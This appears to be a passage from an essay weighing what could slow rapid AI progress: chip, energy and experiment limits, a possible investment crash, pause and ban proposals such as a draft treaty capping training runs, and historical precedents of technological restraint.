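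But a crash would leave the chips and the knowledge in place. The same forum commenter guesses that a bursting bubble might leave models in 2031 with a third of the computing power they would otherwise have had. The optimistic forecast was 200 to 400 times the computing power today's models use, so a third of that would still be at least 65 times as much. A threefold shortfall is about a year's growth at the recent pace. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and both times it recovered.

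### Time for experiments and checking

Faster thinking doesn't speed up slow experiments. If AI makes it easier to come up with ideas but not to test them, testing will become the bottleneck in research.

Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten ideas a month and can test only ten. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory will have 120 untested ones after a year and will have completed no more experiments than before. But if AI can also tell which ideas are most promising, the laboratory can test the best ten of every twenty and should make more discoveries.

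A shortage of experiments limits AI research less than it limits medical research, because most AI experiments run on computers. Companies can run more of them by buying more chips, so the shortage of experiments in AI is partly a shortage of chips. A drug trial may have to last years because side effects take years to appear, and such waits slow human scientists too.

### How far are chips from the limits of physics?

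In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. At room temperature, where T is about 300, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. That is about 1,100 watts per H100, including cooling. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation takes about 1.1 × 10⁻¹² joules, nearly 400 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

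The comparison exaggerates the gap, because one operation erases many bits. If we assume it erases a thousand, present hardware uses about 400,000 times the minimum energy. If efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year, engineers would need about 38 years to close that gap, and other obstacles would probably slow them first. Landauer's bound also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased less could use less energy.

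The minimum energy for erasing a bit is no barrier near the human level, because the brain also uses far more than the minimum. A brain runs on about 15 watts, and very roughly 10¹⁵ signals cross the connections between its neurons each second, so each signal uses about five million times the energy needed to erase a bit. Machines have passed the best people in several fields with hardware that is also far from the limit. The bound restricts only the amount of computing per joule, and a company can buy more energy.

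### Would people choose to stop?

Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely, in which people lose the wish to build more intelligent machines or prevent others from building them. Governments could use laws, money or military force to prevent such work, but he doubts that anyone could do so indefinitely.

When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not block such machines, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built them first. He thought an arms race might follow once governments understood what was at stake.

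This reasoning depends on what governments expect the winner to gain. If the first country to build superintelligence could control it, losing the race would be a disaster, so each side would have a reason to continue even if both would prefer to stop. If nobody could control it, winning would be as bad as losing, and each side would gain by stopping as long as it could confirm that the other had stopped too. Evidence that superintelligence would be uncontrollable could make a treaty easier to reach, while uncertainty about this makes governments more likely to keep racing.

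### Proposals to pause, cap or ban

Ord lists several possible restrictions on self-improving AI. Governments could ban some approaches outright, limit how much capabilities may rise each month, or require a pause whenever AI reaches a certain level. Anthropic wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would slow self-improvement without stopping it.

Public appeals have gone further. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but the leading companies did not pause. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The signers include Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey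 Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

Opponents of a pause often argue that it would let China take the lead in AI. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in AI and the West would not. In July 2025, the White House published its AI plan under the title "Winning the Race". Others object that a worldwide ban would give dangerous power to whoever enforced it, or would delay cures for diseases.

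Existing laws let companies build AI models as capable as they like, provided they take certain precautions. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks from their most powerful models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A California law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

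The most detailed plan for a ban is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. It would also require monitoring of every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Even 16 H100s running at full speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in about two years, and the data centre in Abilene could do it in about 15 minutes.

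Inspectors would have some advantages, because chip production is highly concentrated and large data centres are hard to hide. The IEA already tracks 93 of the largest AI sites by satellite. Better algorithms would be harder to control. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic improvements make training about 3.5 times as efficient each year. After four years at that rate, a training run of the permitted size would achieve what takes 150 times as much computing today. Progress would slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, but to keep working, a cap on training runs would still have to be lowered over time or combined with limits on research. The MIRI draft includes such limits, but inspectors couldn't easily find out what a small group of researchers had discovered.

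### Technologies that people have restrained

Human cloning is the most encouraging precedent for people choosing to stop a technology. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries banned cloning people. In 2005, the United Nations called for a worldwide ban in a non-binding declaration. Nobody has shown that they have cloned a baby, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys two decades after Dolly.

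Countries have given up very little by not cloning humans. Most people find human cloning repugnant, and couples who have trouble conceiving usually have other options. Cloning is also dangerous. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Most importantly, a country that allowed cloning would gain no power over its neighbours. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar norm by editing the genes of human embryos, which led to the birth of twins in 2018. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and other countries did not rush to copy him.

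Supersonic passenger flight ended mainly because it was unprofitable. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel, and only 14 entered airline service. The United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, which ruled out many profitable routes. Slower aircraft took passengers to the same places for much less money. Supersonic passenger flight may return, however. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft, and that June President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban.

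Scientists have also paused their own work. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species. The following year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on safety rules, and most of the research resumed. Scientists observed the pause partly because they expected it to be short.

Weapons are a closer comparison, because rivals gain from breaking the rules. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran an enormous programme to develop them. The treaty had no inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did keep to their 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Each could detect a violation from far away, and they gave up little because they could continue testing underground.

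In these cases restraint lasted where people had little to gain by breaking it or could expect others to notice. AI companies and governments would have a great deal to gain by breaking a ban on superintelligence, so the ban would have to rely mainly on detection. Large training runs would probably be easier to detect than biological weapons. The ban would also have to last. With a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have an even chance of lasting 34 years but only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century.

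### How large are these counterforces?

The table gives rough judgements, assuming no war or other catastrophe destroys the industry. The shortages of text and experiments are partly built-in limits, as is a crash caused by diminishing returns.

| Counterforce | Likely size | Likely duration | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage | Moderate slowdown | Several years | High, as new factories open |
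| Electricity shortage | Moderate slowdown, worst where grids are full | Into the 2030s | High but slow, because power lines take years |
| Shortage of human text | Small where computers can check answers, larger elsewhere | Lasting | Depends on new training methods |
| Investment crash | Large slowdown | A few years, perhaps a decade | High, because chips and knowledge remain |
| Slow experiments and checking | Small in mathematics, large in medicine | Lasting | Partial, through better simulations and choice of experiments |
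| Compulsory waiting periods | Small to moderate slowdown | As long as the law lasts | High, since a new law could end them |
| Pause by one country | Small to moderate, because rivals continue | Months to years | Very high |
| International ban with inspections | Near halt | Years to decades | High, since one major power could end it by leaving |
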